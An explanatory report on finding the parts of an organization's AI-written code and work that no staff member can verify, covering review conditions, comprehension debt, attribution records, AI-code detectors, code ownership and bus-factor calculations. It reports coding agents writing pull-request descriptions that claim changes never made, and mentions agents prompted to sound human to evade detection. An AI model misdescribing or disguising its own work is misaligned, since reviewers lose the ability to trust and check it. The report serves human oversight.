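# Mapping where no human in an organization can verify AI-produced work

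## What it means that no human can verify a piece of work

Organizations now rely on a great deal of AI-produced work, especially program code, but also analyses, reports and legal documents. To verify a piece of work is to check whether it does what it should, closely enough to find any serious error. Someone on the staff could probably verify most of this work in a few hours, but there is some that no one there could verify. Those parts look like the others, since the code runs and the documents read well, so an organization has to search for them. The search is easiest in software, because programmers keep a dated record of almost every change.

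### How a code change reaches its users

A program's files are its codebase. They are kept in a repository, which stores every earlier version and records who made each change. GitHub's *About pull requests*, a help page from a company that hosts repositories, describes the usual way to make a change. An author creates a branch, which is a separate copy to work on, and saves changes to it as commits. The author then opens a pull request, which proposes adding those changes to the main version. Automated tests run the new code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Other people read the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and comment, ask for corrections or approve. Someone then merges the pull request, which makes the changes part of the main version, and users get them with the next release.

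An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and it can take over most of this route. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one such product. When a person assigns it a task, such as fixing a bug, the agent searches the repository, makes a plan, edits files on a branch, runs the tests, writes the commit messages and opens the pull request. Teams can also set it to start automatically, on a schedule or when someone reports a problem.

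Before agents, the author of every change had worked out how to make it, and the review was a second opinion. When an agent is the author, the reviewer may be the first person to think about the code at all. GitHub has a rule that partly addresses this. In repositories that require approvals, whoever asked Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so a second person has to look. No repository setting can ensure that this person is able to judge the code.

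The AI company Anthropic reported that its agent, Claude Code, had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and reports interviews with 20 people who build agents for software engineering. One interviewee had not written a line of code by hand in six months and guessed they had submitted more than 100,000 lines.

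### Four conditions for a check

A blind spot is a unit of work where the organization accepts AI output even though no available person could detect a serious error in it. The unit can be a file, a module (a group of files that do one job), a running service or a step in a workflow. A serious error is one whose consequences the organization would not tolerate, such as payments to the wrong account, as opposed to a cosmetic flaw like a crooked button.

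To detect such an error, a person has to meet four conditions:

1. access to the work and knowledge of its purpose;
2. the competence to judge it;
3. enough time;
4. a basis for judgement other than the AI's own explanation.

Missing any one of them is enough to fail, but colleagues can cover for each other. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 articles, blog posts and reports, mostly by practitioners, argues that a gap in one developer's knowledge does harm only when nobody else on the team can fill it.

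A reviewer needs access to the purpose of the work as well as the files, and the purpose is easier to lose. Suppose an agent adds a rule to a billing program that waives a fee for customers in one country. A reviewer can see what the rule does but can't tell whether it is right, because nobody wrote down who wanted it or why. When a person wrote the code, the reviewer could usually ask them. One engineer told Lyu and colleagues that some of the reasons behind code pass only by word of mouth. A practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues complained that whatever an agent's session held is "simply gone" when the session ends.

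*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026), an analysis of students' project diaries, gives an example of a failure of competence. Some of the students had committed AI-written code without knowing why it worked. This caused no difficulty until later in the project, when the code had to change and they could not change it. People who can't alter a piece of code are also unlikely to spot a subtle error in it.

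Competence to verify code comes in degrees and depends on how a person came by the code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and developers three short programming tasks. Each participant wrote one program alone, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written alone, 80% in the code they had made with the chatbot and 66.9% in the code they had never seen. They also took twice as long to check the unseen code as their own, and 12.7% of the places they marked as wrong in the unseen code were correct, compared with 2.4% in their own.

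Someone reviewing an agent's pull request is mostly in the position of a participant with unseen code, but has a harder job. Each task in the experiment called for a single method (one named block of code), and the participants knew that it contained errors. A reviewer new to a large system would probably find fewer than two thirds of the errors.

The simplest condition is having enough time to check the work. An engineer told Lyu and colleagues that a week's commits used to total a few hundred lines but now total 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them. A reviewer who spent an entire 40-hour week reading would have to cover 500 lines an hour to get through 20,000.

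Busy reviewers rely on a pull request's description, and agents write the descriptions of their own pull requests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared description and code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) as clear mismatches. The true share may well be higher, since the scoring method missed nearly half of the mismatches in a sample that people had labelled. The flagged rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Teams rejected most of the 406 but merged 115. Annotators also sorted a smaller set of full and partial mismatches by hand. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of that set, was a description that listed changes the agent had never made.

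Still, most descriptions fit the code, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) likewise reports that they generally agree. This agreement doesn't show that the code is right, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will write the wrong code and then describe it accurately. Tests that the agent wrote for its own code have the same weakness. A reviewer needs something that didn't come from the agent: a specification that a person wrote, a case with a known right answer, or their own understanding of what the system should do.

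### Nobody looked, nobody could tell, nobody had time

After a serious error, people naturally complain that nobody checked the work. That complaint can mean very different things, and a manager who misunderstands it will pay for a remedy that doesn't fix the problem.

In a 2026 survey of over 1,100 professional developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, only 48% said they always verify AI-written code before committing it. Unreviewed code isn't necessarily a blind spot, because a colleague may have the knowledge and time to check it. An organization can fix the lack of review by requiring a person's approval before each merge and having someone enforce that rule.

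In other places, a person reviewed the work, saw nothing wrong and approved it, but would have approved a faulty version just as readily. Well-formatted code makes this easier. One developer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues admitted that on opening a polished AI-written change, "My lizard brain whispers: 'This seems fine.'" Because more reviewing won't help, the organization has to acquire the missing competence by training someone, hiring someone or paying an outside expert. Failing that, it can have the work redone in a form that the staff can follow, or keep agents out of that part of the system.

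Sometimes an engineer could find the error but has forty other changes waiting. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that this used to be less of a problem because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept up without anybody planning for it. Agents write code faster than anyone reads it. While the shortage of reviewers lasts, the unit is a blind spot because no available person can check it, but this is the easiest kind to clear. The engineer already understands the code, so the remedy is to take other work off them or reduce the flow of changes, rather than to train them. Some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues follow a personal rule of never generating more code than they can review in one sitting.

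Confusing these cases can do damage. Suppose a company discovers unreviewed code in a module that nobody on the staff understands, and responds by making approval mandatory. Someone will then approve the code without understanding it. The module will be as dangerous as before but harder to find, because the record will show that a person reviewed it. If the company has one expert who understands the module, the same rule will lengthen that expert's queue.

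### Comprehension debt

Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that save effort now and create more work later. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines a newer, related term, comprehension debt, as the growing gap between the amount of code in a system and the amount that any person really understands. The term slightly predates that essay, and Sanglé-Ferrière (2025), in *The real problem with AI coding*, credits Jason Gorman with coining it.

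Developers notice technical debt because builds slow down and everybody dreads touching certain modules, but comprehension debt can grow unnoticed for months while the code is clean and the tests pass. Osmani retells a case from Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria. In the seventh week of a project, a student team found that it could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. Nobody on the team could explain why they had designed the system as they had, or how its parts fitted together.

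Osmani thinks this debt mostly builds up without anyone deciding to take it on. But the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed often knew they were taking it on. One was sure the AI-written code contained "a landmine" and saw no choice but to carry on. Presumably both happen, and the difference matters to anyone looking for blind spots because staff can point to the gaps they know about, while the others show up only in records and tests.

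Osmani's definition is too blunt to show where the danger lies, though, because it counts a thousand lines of a throwaway prototype the same as a thousand lines of the payment system. Tavantzis and colleagues use a related term, cognitive debt, for the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. By that definition, the prototype adds almost no debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) concludes that a team can use AI heavily and have little debt, provided its members test, explain and rework what they get, while a single opaque component in a critical place can create a large debt. Even an accurate count of AI-written lines would therefore not show where the blind spots are.

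Some engineers doubt that the debt will ever need repaying. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed compared agents to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Programmers distrusted compilers at first and checked their output by hand, but most eventually stopped. Agents may well earn that kind of trust for some tasks. But a compiler translates code that already specifies what the program will do, whereas an agent starts from a request in ordinary language and fills in whatever the request left open. It might have to decide what happens to an empty order, or which of two customers with the same name gets the refund. Somebody still has to judge whether it filled those gaps correctly.

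### What engineers report

A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, gives a rough sense of scale. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, November 2026) reports responses from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code that those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organizations have clear standards for reviewing AI code and apply them consistently.

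CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and gains if readers worry about review. The answers are also respondents' impressions of their own workplaces, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

According to 82% of respondents, developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system, and 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. If these answers are accurate, uncertain reviewers are a bigger problem in these organizations than skipped reviews. The answers don't show that the organizations are full of blind spots, because an unsure reviewer may have a colleague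 who would know. Finding that out requires inspecting each unit rather than surveying individuals.

### The order of the search

The search starts with a list of what AI produced, since every later measurement is a share of something on that list. The organization then finds out who knows each unit, including the bus factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. Version histories and review records show the review coverage, the share of accepted changes that a person reviewed. Measuring the detection rate, the share of serious errors that reviewers find in the work they review, requires testing the reviewers. Because this is expensive, it makes sense to begin with the units where the other measurements look worrying. Where human review is inadequate, the organization has to work out how much tests, mathematical proofs and AI reviewers catch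 instead. The same questions apply to work other than code, but the records are poorer. The map combines the answers for every unit, and managers can use it to decide where their few capable reviewers should work and how much freedom agents should have in each unit.

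## Listing the work that AI produced

An inventory of AI-produced work has one row for each unit of work, so the organization first has to decide how large a unit should be. Each row records how much of the unit came from AI, which tools produced it, and the evidence for both.

### Choosing the unit

Files are the easiest unit to list for code because version control already tracks changes file by file. A count by file can show that an agent wrote nearly all of the refund code in a billing program that people otherwise wrote. But many errors come from how files interact. If one file stores prices in cents and another reads them as dollars, each looks fine on its own. A large codebase may also have tens of thousands of files, too many for a manager to look through.

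A module would probably contain both files, so a single entry would cover the confusion over cents and dollars. A module is also roughly the amount of code that one engineer can know well. But averaging over a module can hide important AI-written code. An agent may have written only 2% of a module, but that 2% may include the code that determines who gets a refund.

Services are larger still. A service is a program that runs by itself and answers requests from other programs, and a team is usually responsible for it. An organization can easily say what would happen if its payment service failed, but it has more trouble saying who understands the service, since each team member may know a different part.

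Examining workflow steps, such as approving refunds above $500, can reveal AI work that never enters a repository. An employee might paste each customer's complaint into a chatbot and follow its advice. No version history records that, so somebody has to ask the people who do the job.

For most software, modules seem the best default unit, with separate entries for files where an error would be serious. It's still worth collecting the data by file, because file totals can be added up into module totals later but not the reverse.

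Companies usually publish a single average instead of a list. Google and Microsoft both disclosed in 2025 that AI wrote over 20% of their new code, according to *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written code in public repositories. In a company with ten modules of equal size, an average of 20% could mean that agents wrote a fifth of every module, alongside engineers who wrote the rest and can judge the whole. It could also mean that agents wrote two entire modules and nobody has read either.

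Contributions can be very uneven. Liu and colleagues found that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was the top contributor to the company's public repository for a C compiler, with 3,957 commits and nearly 500,000 added lines in a few weeks.

### Accounts, labels and co-author lines

The simplest evidence that a change came from AI is the account that submitted it. GitHub Copilot and Devin open pull requests under their own bot accounts. But developers also run agents on their own computers and submit the results under their own names. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), a study of how to recognize agents from their pull requests, therefore considers the account an unreliable guide to who wrote a change.

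Pull requests can carry other clues. A team can ask its developers to add a label such as "AI-assisted", and several agents start their branch names with a fixed word, such as "codex" or "cursor". But people forget to add labels and can rename branches, and a commit made directly to the main branch has no pull request to label.

Liu and colleagues used commit metadata, which stays in the version history with the code, to identify about 302,600 AI-authored commits in 6,299 public repositories. They first searched GitHub's public activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for repositories that showed signs of AI use, then copied each one and scanned its whole history on every branch. They counted a commit as AI-authored if a known tool appeared in the account's login, the author's name, the author's email address or a "Co-authored-by" line in the commit message. They found such traces of 29 tools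 and analysed the five with the most commits (Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin). A company could run the same scan on its own repositories.

Two of the researchers then checked 100 of these commits by hand. The attribution to AI was correct in all 99 that they could verify, and the repository of the other had disappeared. So it is reasonable to believe metadata that names an AI tool. But the sample included only commits with a trace of AI use, so the check can't show how much AI-written code leaves no trace. The researchers acknowledged this, and they didn't compare AI-written commits with human ones because they had no reliable way to find commits that were purely human.

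Metadata also applies to a whole commit, even if a person wrote half of it. Ghaleb points out that a user can remove co-author lines with one line of configuration. Co-author lines are also easy to falsify, because they contain whatever the person committing types. *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), a draft internet standard, raises the same problem with the "Signed-off-by" line, which a developer uses to attest to having the right to contribute the code.

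Some earlier studies relied on even weaker evidence, such as the presence of a tool's configuration file in the repository. Such a file shows that somebody set the tool up, but not which code the tool wrote.

### Attribution line by line

Programmers can use the command git blame to see who last changed each line of a file. But *Agent Trace* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that the command doesn't show whether the change came from a person, an AI or both. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, proposed a way to record this information, and *Agent Trace* assesses that proposal.

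Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format in which each record lists ranges of lines of code and marks each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A record can also name the AI model and link to the conversation that produced the code. To trace a line, an engineer uses git blame to find the commit that last changed it, opens the record for that commit and looks up the range that contains the line.

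The "unknown" mark matters because without it people tend to count everything unmarked as human. The draft leaves open where to store the records and how to handle rebasing, in which developers replay their commits on top of newer code. Rebasing gives the commits new identifiers, so the old records no longer match them.

Git AI, a tool that is now part of OpenAI, already does much of this. Whenever a supported agent edits a file, the agent notifies the tool, which marks the new lines as AI-written. The tool treats anything that changes between the agent's edits as human work. When the developer commits, it attaches a note linking each AI-written line to the session that produced it, and it updates the notes after a rebase. Its makers list some gaps, such as files that developers move with Git's move command.

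Git AI supports twelve agents that run on a developer's computer and four that run in the cloud. If a developer copies code from a chatbot in a web browser, no agent notifies the tool, so it will presumably record the code as human-written. The tool also can't reconstruct who wrote code before it was installed, so a company that starts using it today will have good records of next year's code but will need other evidence for its older code.

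All of these records depend on the honesty of whoever controls the computer. TRACE, a standard that the Linux Foundation introduced in August 2026, addresses a related problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) compares TRACE records to a tamper-resistant receipt for what an agent did. They could help an auditor who doubts a company's account of its agents, but the company would still need line-level records to know where the agents' code ended up.

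### Chat logs and detectors

For older code, an organization can compare saved AI conversations with the lines in its repositories, as researchers have done with ChatGPT. This comparison fails if the developer used a personal account, deleted the conversation or rewrote the code before committing it. Very short lines will also match by chance, since thousands of programs contain them. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a format that stores the record of a session together with the files it produced, so future investigators would not have to guess which files came from AI.

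Statistical detectors need no cooperation from the tool or the developer. Ghaleb trained one on pull requests by five agents and by people, after deleting the agents' names, links and co-author lines. On equal numbers of AI and human pull requests, it reached an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are AI's with the share of AI's items that the detector flags, and a perfect detector scores 1.

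Most of the useful signal came from how agents describe their work. The detector scored 0.85 when given only the title and description, and 0.65 when given only the code. The title-and-description version scored 0.81 on repositories it had not seen in training.

These results suggest that a developer who has an agent write the code but describes it in their own words would probably get past such a detector, while one who writes the code by hand and asks an AI for a neat description might be flagged. Ghaleb adds that a user could instruct the agent to write in a plainer, more human style. New agents are also a problem. Ghaleb left one agent out of training and tested whether the detector would recognize its pull requests as unfamiliar. He judged the results good enough for deciding which pull requests to look at more closely, but not for settling who wrote them.

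Git AI's makers go further and call detecting AI code an "anti-pattern", programmers' term for a common but bad practice. They have a rival method to promote, but the weak result for code alone supports them. Still, a recording tool installed later can't cover changes made in 2025, and for those a detector can at least suggest which developers to ask.

### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on how people treat agents' work uses a public dataset called AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests by five agents. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger release, which has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and covers pull requests up to August 1, 2025. It includes a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users'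 bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). For this subset, the dataset also provides reviews, comments and code changes.

Li and colleagues built the first release by searching GitHub for a different sign for each agent. Ghaleb's counts below cover the curated subset, minus 16 pull requests he removed because their data was incomplete.

| Agent | What the search looked for | Pull requests in the subset |
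|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | branch name starting with "codex/" | 21,793 |
| GitHub Copilot | branch name starting with "copilot/", plus the account name | 4,967 |
| Devin | Devin's bot account | 4,822 |
| Cursor | branch name starting with "cursor/" | 1,540 |
| Claude Code | the text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 458 |

Codex accounts for 65% of the subset, and the search for its pull requests began only on May 16, 2025, so an average over all five agents mostly describes Codex's first eleven weeks. Claude Code's count is almost certainly too low because the search found only pull requests that still had the co-author line.

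The dataset is also getting old. Agents have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, so error rates from that time are a poor guide to current ones. Researchers still use the dataset, and *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) took its sample from AIDev. The data are probably a better guide to how people organize review, which changes more slowly than the agents do, although public projects may not resemble companies.

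AIDev also contains 6,618 supposedly human pull requests for comparison. Li and colleagues drew these from popular repositories, leaving out those they had attributed to agents, so an agent's pull request without a recognized sign could be counted as human.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a study of how people review agents' work, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) searched for "[bot]" in account names and for the names of AI tools in descriptions, then inspected every match. They removed 1,044 pull requests, nearly 16% of the human group. They also found that automated accounts had posted 1,127 supposedly human review comments.

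Ghaleb examined the same 6,618 pull requests and counted only those with explicit signs of AI authorship, which came to 334, or 5%. The most likely reason for the gap is that Duma and colleagues also removed ordinary bots, which follow fixed rules and don't use AI. Ghaleb's detector rated 693 of the pull requests, or 10.5%, as more likely AI than human. Whatever the exact number, mixing agents' work into the human group tends to hide differences between the two groups, so a study that used the uncleaned data may have understated them.

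### Estimating what the labels miss

A company that counts every unlabelled change as human work makes the same mistake with its own records. Checking a random sample lets it correct the total but not the individual entries.

Suppose developers made 1,000 changes last quarter and 300 of them carry some sign of AI authorship. Someone picks 100 of the other 700 at random and asks the developers how they made each one, looking at chat logs where these exist. It turns out that AI made 20 of the 100. If the same share holds for all 700, AI made about 140 of them, and the company's total is 440 rather than 300:

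300 + 700 × (20 ÷ 100) = 440

The sample might, by chance, contain more or fewer AI-made changes than is typical. This uncertainty is usually measured by the standard error, which for a share p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n), or √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.04 here. About 95% of the time, the true share lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so between 12% and 28%. That means between 84 and 196 unlabelled AI changes and a total between 384 and 496, which is well above 300 even at the low end.

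This range accounts only for sampling error. Developers may have forgotten how they made a change, and if the company forbids some AI tools, they have a reason not to admit using them. Both problems would make 440 too low. Asking within days of the change helps, as does promising that nobody will get into trouble for the answer.

Running a detector over all 700 changes would be quicker, but a count of its flags can be misleading. Suppose the detector is right 89% of the time about both AI and human changes. It would flag 125 of the 140 changes that AI made and 62 of the 560 that people made. The company would count 187 AI changes, and a third of those flags would be wrong. The flags are more useful for deciding where to sample heavily, provided that the company also checks some changes that the detector passed and weights the two groups by their size.

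A sample large enough to estimate AI's share of changes across a whole company gives a very imprecise estimate for a single module. If the company has 20 modules of similar size, 100 checks come to about five each. If one of a module's five checked changes turns out to be AI's, the true share could be under 1% or over 70%. It makes more sense to use most of the checks on modules where an error would be serious, and to record unlabelled work in the others as unknown.

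## Measuring who knows each part of a codebase

An inventory can show that an agent wrote most of a company's refund code, but not whether anyone on staff could judge it. Questioning every engineer about every file would take months in a large company, so researchers and toolmakers estimate people's knowledge from the version history, assuming that whoever wrote a piece of code probably understands it. That assumption worked fairly well when people wrote the code.

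### Code ownership

Code ownership is the share of a file or module that the version history attributes to each contributor. If a module has had 200 commits and one engineer made 120 of them, that engineer owns 60% of it.

*Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) compared ownership with faults in the binaries, or compiled files, that make up Windows Vista and Windows 7. It defined a minor contributor to a binary as anyone who had made less than 5% of the changes to it. Binaries with many minor contributors tended to have more faults, both before and after release, and those with a strong main owner tended to have fewer.

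Part of the reason may be that people who rarely touch a component don't know it well. But Bird and colleagues also suspected that when many developers each contribute a little, they communicate poorly and make changes that don't work together. Only the lack of knowledge matters for finding code that nobody understands. If a single AI agent wrote a whole file, the file has a perfect ownership score and no coordination problem, but there may be no person who understands it.

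Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, repeated the study on four Microsoft products, this time with files and directories as units. Files in which no engineer had made at least half of the commits had about six times as many bugs as the rest. The researchers also trained a model to identify directories with at least one bug from ownership figures alone, and about three quarters of the directories it flagged had one. A model given only the number of edits was right about fewer than one in five of the directories it flagged, so the ownership figures did more than reflect how often a directory was edited.

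They then interviewed engineers on Microsoft Office, where managers discouraged strong ownership. The engineers worried about files they hadn't expected to be shared, but not about files they knew many people shared, because an expert on the area approved changes to those. So the person who knew a file best was sometimes its reviewer, who might own very little of it.

*Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) examined six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. Depending on the release, 67% to 86% of the developers who contributed to a module had only reviewed changes to it and had written none. The researchers also calculated ownership from reviews, splitting the credit for each change equally among its reviewers. Between 13% and 58% of the contributors classed as minor by authorship became major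 once their reviews counted. Modules were more likely to have faults after release when many of the people involved had neither written nor reviewed much of them.

The link between ownership and faults doesn't hold everywhere. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc) found only a weak link in seven open-source Java systems. Large modules had more faults, and ownership added little once size was taken into account. The earlier *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Bird, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found the link in Windows Vista, the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser, though its strength varied among them. Ownership probably works best as a guide in company code.

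*Code Ownership* (2024) compared ownership by commits with ownership by lines across 25 releases of open-source software, and the two methods identified different sets of main developers. Ownership by commits was more strongly linked with quality, while ownership by lines suits questions of accountability, such as who should get credit for the code.

Programmers also use the word "owner" for someone with an assigned duty. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) describes GitHub's CODEOWNERS feature, which since 2017 has let a team list the people responsible for each file and automatically requests their review when it changes. The list shows whom to contact about a file, but it isn't evidence that they know the code, because a manager can list someone who has never opened the file.

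### Degree of authorship

A simple share of commits gives no extra credit for creating a file, although the person who designed it usually knows it better than someone who later fixed a typo. The degree of authorship, or DOA, does give that credit. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, used this formula to score each developer on each file:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)

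FA (first authorship) is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL (deliveries) is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC (acceptances) is the number everyone else has made. Creating a file raises the score by nearly as much as making seven later changes. Each change by someone else lowers the score by less than the one before, because ln, the natural logarithm, rises more slowly as its input grows. The first such change lowers it by 0.22 points and the hundred-and-first by about 0.003.

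To count as an author of the file, a developer must pass two thresholds:

- The developer's score, divided by the highest score anyone has on that file, must be above 0.75.
- The score itself must be at least 3.293.

The second number is the constant at the start of the formula, so someone who didn't create the file passes only if the credit for their own changes is at least as large as the deduction for everyone else's.

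Avelino and colleagues took the weights from earlier experiments on other systems and set the thresholds by inspecting 120 files from six popular projects. With these thresholds, 64% of the authors they identified were also the top developer according to git blame, and 91% were among its top three. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but git blame also records who typed the code, so it can't confirm that the authors understood it.

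### A file that an agent wrote

Suppose an agent created a file and changed it 12 times, Ana changed it 3 times and Ben changed it once. For the agent, the other people's changes come to 4. For Ana they come to 13, and for Ben to 15:

Agent: 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 12 − 0.321 ln(1 + 4) = 5.84

Ana: 3.293 + 0.164 × 3 − 0.321 ln(1 + 13) = 2.94

Ben: 3.293 + 0.164 × 1 − 0.321 ln(1 + 15) = 2.57

Ana's score is about half of the agent's and Ben's is lower, so both fail the first threshold. Both scores are also below 3.293. The file has no human author, which makes it an orphan. If the agent made no further changes to the file, Ana would need to make eight more changes to count as an author under the formula.

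This result depends on the agent having its own name in the history, and many agents commit under the name of the developer who runs them. In that case Ana appears to have created the file and changed it 15 times, with one change by somebody else:

3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 15 − 0.321 ln(1 + 1) = 6.63

The file now looks well covered, although Ana knows exactly as much about it as before.

Deleting the agent's commits before the calculation to measure only people also gives a wrong result. Ana then has three changes to Ben's one, and even with no credit for creating the file she scores 3.56, which passes both thresholds.

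| How the analyst treats the agent's commits | Agent | Ana | Ben | Human authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them under the agent's name | 5.84 | 2.94 | 2.57 | None |
| Counts them as Ana's | – | 6.63 | 2.57 | Ana |
| Deletes them | – | 3.56 | 3.01 | Ana |

The safe procedure is to include the agent when calculating scores, so that its changes lower everyone else's, and to exclude it only when listing the people who know the file.

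A simple ownership share can mislead even when the names are right. Ana made 3 of the 16 changes, or 19%, and Ben made 6%. Under the 5% rule from the Windows study, both would be major contributors. Greiler and colleagues raised the cut-off to 50% because files have far fewer contributors than Windows binaries. Under that rule, neither would qualify.

### The bus factor

To estimate how few departures would put a project in serious trouble (its bus factor, or truck factor), Avelino and colleagues list the source files, merge the different names and email addresses that belong to one person, and use the degree of authorship to find each file's authors. They then imagine the most important authors leaving one at a time:

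1. Set the count at zero.
2. Calculate the share of the system's files that still have at least one author.
3. If that share is below 50%, stop. The count is the bus factor.
4. Otherwise, remove whoever is an author of the most files, add one to the count and go back to step 2.

Suppose a program has ten files. Ana is an author of five, Ben of four and Carla of two, and Ana and Ben share one file. Removing Ana leaves six files with an author, because Ben still covers the shared one. Removing Ben as well leaves two, fewer than half, so the bus factor is 2. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it makes the best move at each step without looking ahead. It's fast, but when people share many files it can miss a smaller group whose departure would also leave fewer than half the files with an author.

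Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub. The bus factor was 1 in 34% of them and 2 in another 31%, so about 65% depended on one or two people. Linux had the highest bus factor, at 57. *Invisible Labor* (2025), a study of why open-source contributors leave, cites a later sample in which 57% of projects had a bus factor of 1 and 25% had a bus factor of 2.

The researchers then asked the projects' developers whether the results were right, and got usable answers from 62 projects. Among projects with clear replies, developers in 84% agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors. Most of those who disagreed said that someone else had since taken over. A founder who has stopped contributing can keep a high score for years. One developer described the list for his project as right "historically" but not "currently".

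Agreement was weaker on the bus factor itself. Developers in only 53% of the projects agreed, at least partly, that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most of the others expected someone to take over. Two projects had already lost their main author and carried on, although in one of them some problems went unsolved for a long time. An open-source project can recruit a replacement from anyone who uses it, but a company that loses its only expert on the payment code has far fewer people to choose from.

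An organization looking for blind spots needs to know who can judge the code today, rather than whether the project would survive. The 84% result is therefore more relevant, but it dates from 2015, before AI coding agents, and the developers were confirming only who had done most of the work.

There is some evidence that the bus factor predicts whether software will be abandoned. *MALTA* (2026), a study of abandoned software packages, describes it as a significant predictor and says other studies have confirmed this.

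### What goes into the count

Avelino and colleagues calculated a bus factor of 250 for Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, when they counted everything in its repository. Most of the repository was formulas, short files that each tell Homebrew how to install one program, and thousands of people had contributed one or two each. When the researchers excluded the folder of formulas, the bus factor fell to 2. The same thing could happen in a company's repository if it is full of small configuration files that anyone can edit, and a high overall bus factor would then hide how few people know the core.

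The method is just as sensitive to the choice of authorship formula. Avelino and colleagues gave the web framework Rails a bus factor of 9 and Linux a bus factor of 57. A 2025 study, covered below, used a different formula and got 455 for Rails and 604 for Linux. Both projects grew in the meantime, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Some researchers use no authorship formula. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) gives a project a bus factor of 1 if a single author made 80% of its commits. Bus factors are therefore only worth comparing if the same tool produced them with the same settings.

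Counting developers by the names on their commits can also overstate how many people know a project. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) calculated how many developers it takes to account for half of the commits in each of 189.9 million projects. When each spelling of a name counted as a separate person, one developer accounted for at least half of the commits in 90.15% of the projects. After the researchers merged identities that belonged to the same person, that share rose to 96.48%, and the number of projects that seemed to need two or more developers to reach half fell from 18.7 million to 6.7 million. Agents make this worse, because one agent that commits under five engineers' names will look like five people who know the code.

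The total must also include orphan files. Suppose agents rewrite six of the ten files in the earlier example, leaving Ana as the author of two and Ben and Carla of one each. Only 40% of the files now have a human author, so the procedure stops at once with a bus factor of zero. The program is already in the state the metric was meant to warn of. But the published pseudocode builds its list of files from the list of authors, so a tool that followed it literally would leave the orphans out of the total. Of the four files it counted, two would still have an author after Ana was removed, and one after Ben was removed as well. The tool would therefore report a bus factor of 2, the same as before the agents rewrote the files.

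A single bus factor for a whole system is too coarse for a map. *Knowledge Islands* (Cury and Avelino, 2024) presents a free tool that calculates a bus factor for every folder and file and shows how many of a file's authors are still active. By default, the tool counts someone as inactive after a year without commits.

CodeScene's *Knowledge Distribution*, the documentation for a commercial tool, describes a similar analysis of how much code each person has contributed. Users can mark people as former developers, and the tool uses red for the parts of the codebase they dominate. A company could presumably mark its agents' accounts the same way, since in both cases it needs to know who can explain the code now. But CodeScene identifies people by the name on each commit, so it would miss an agent that works under an engineer's name.

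### Discounting the AI's share

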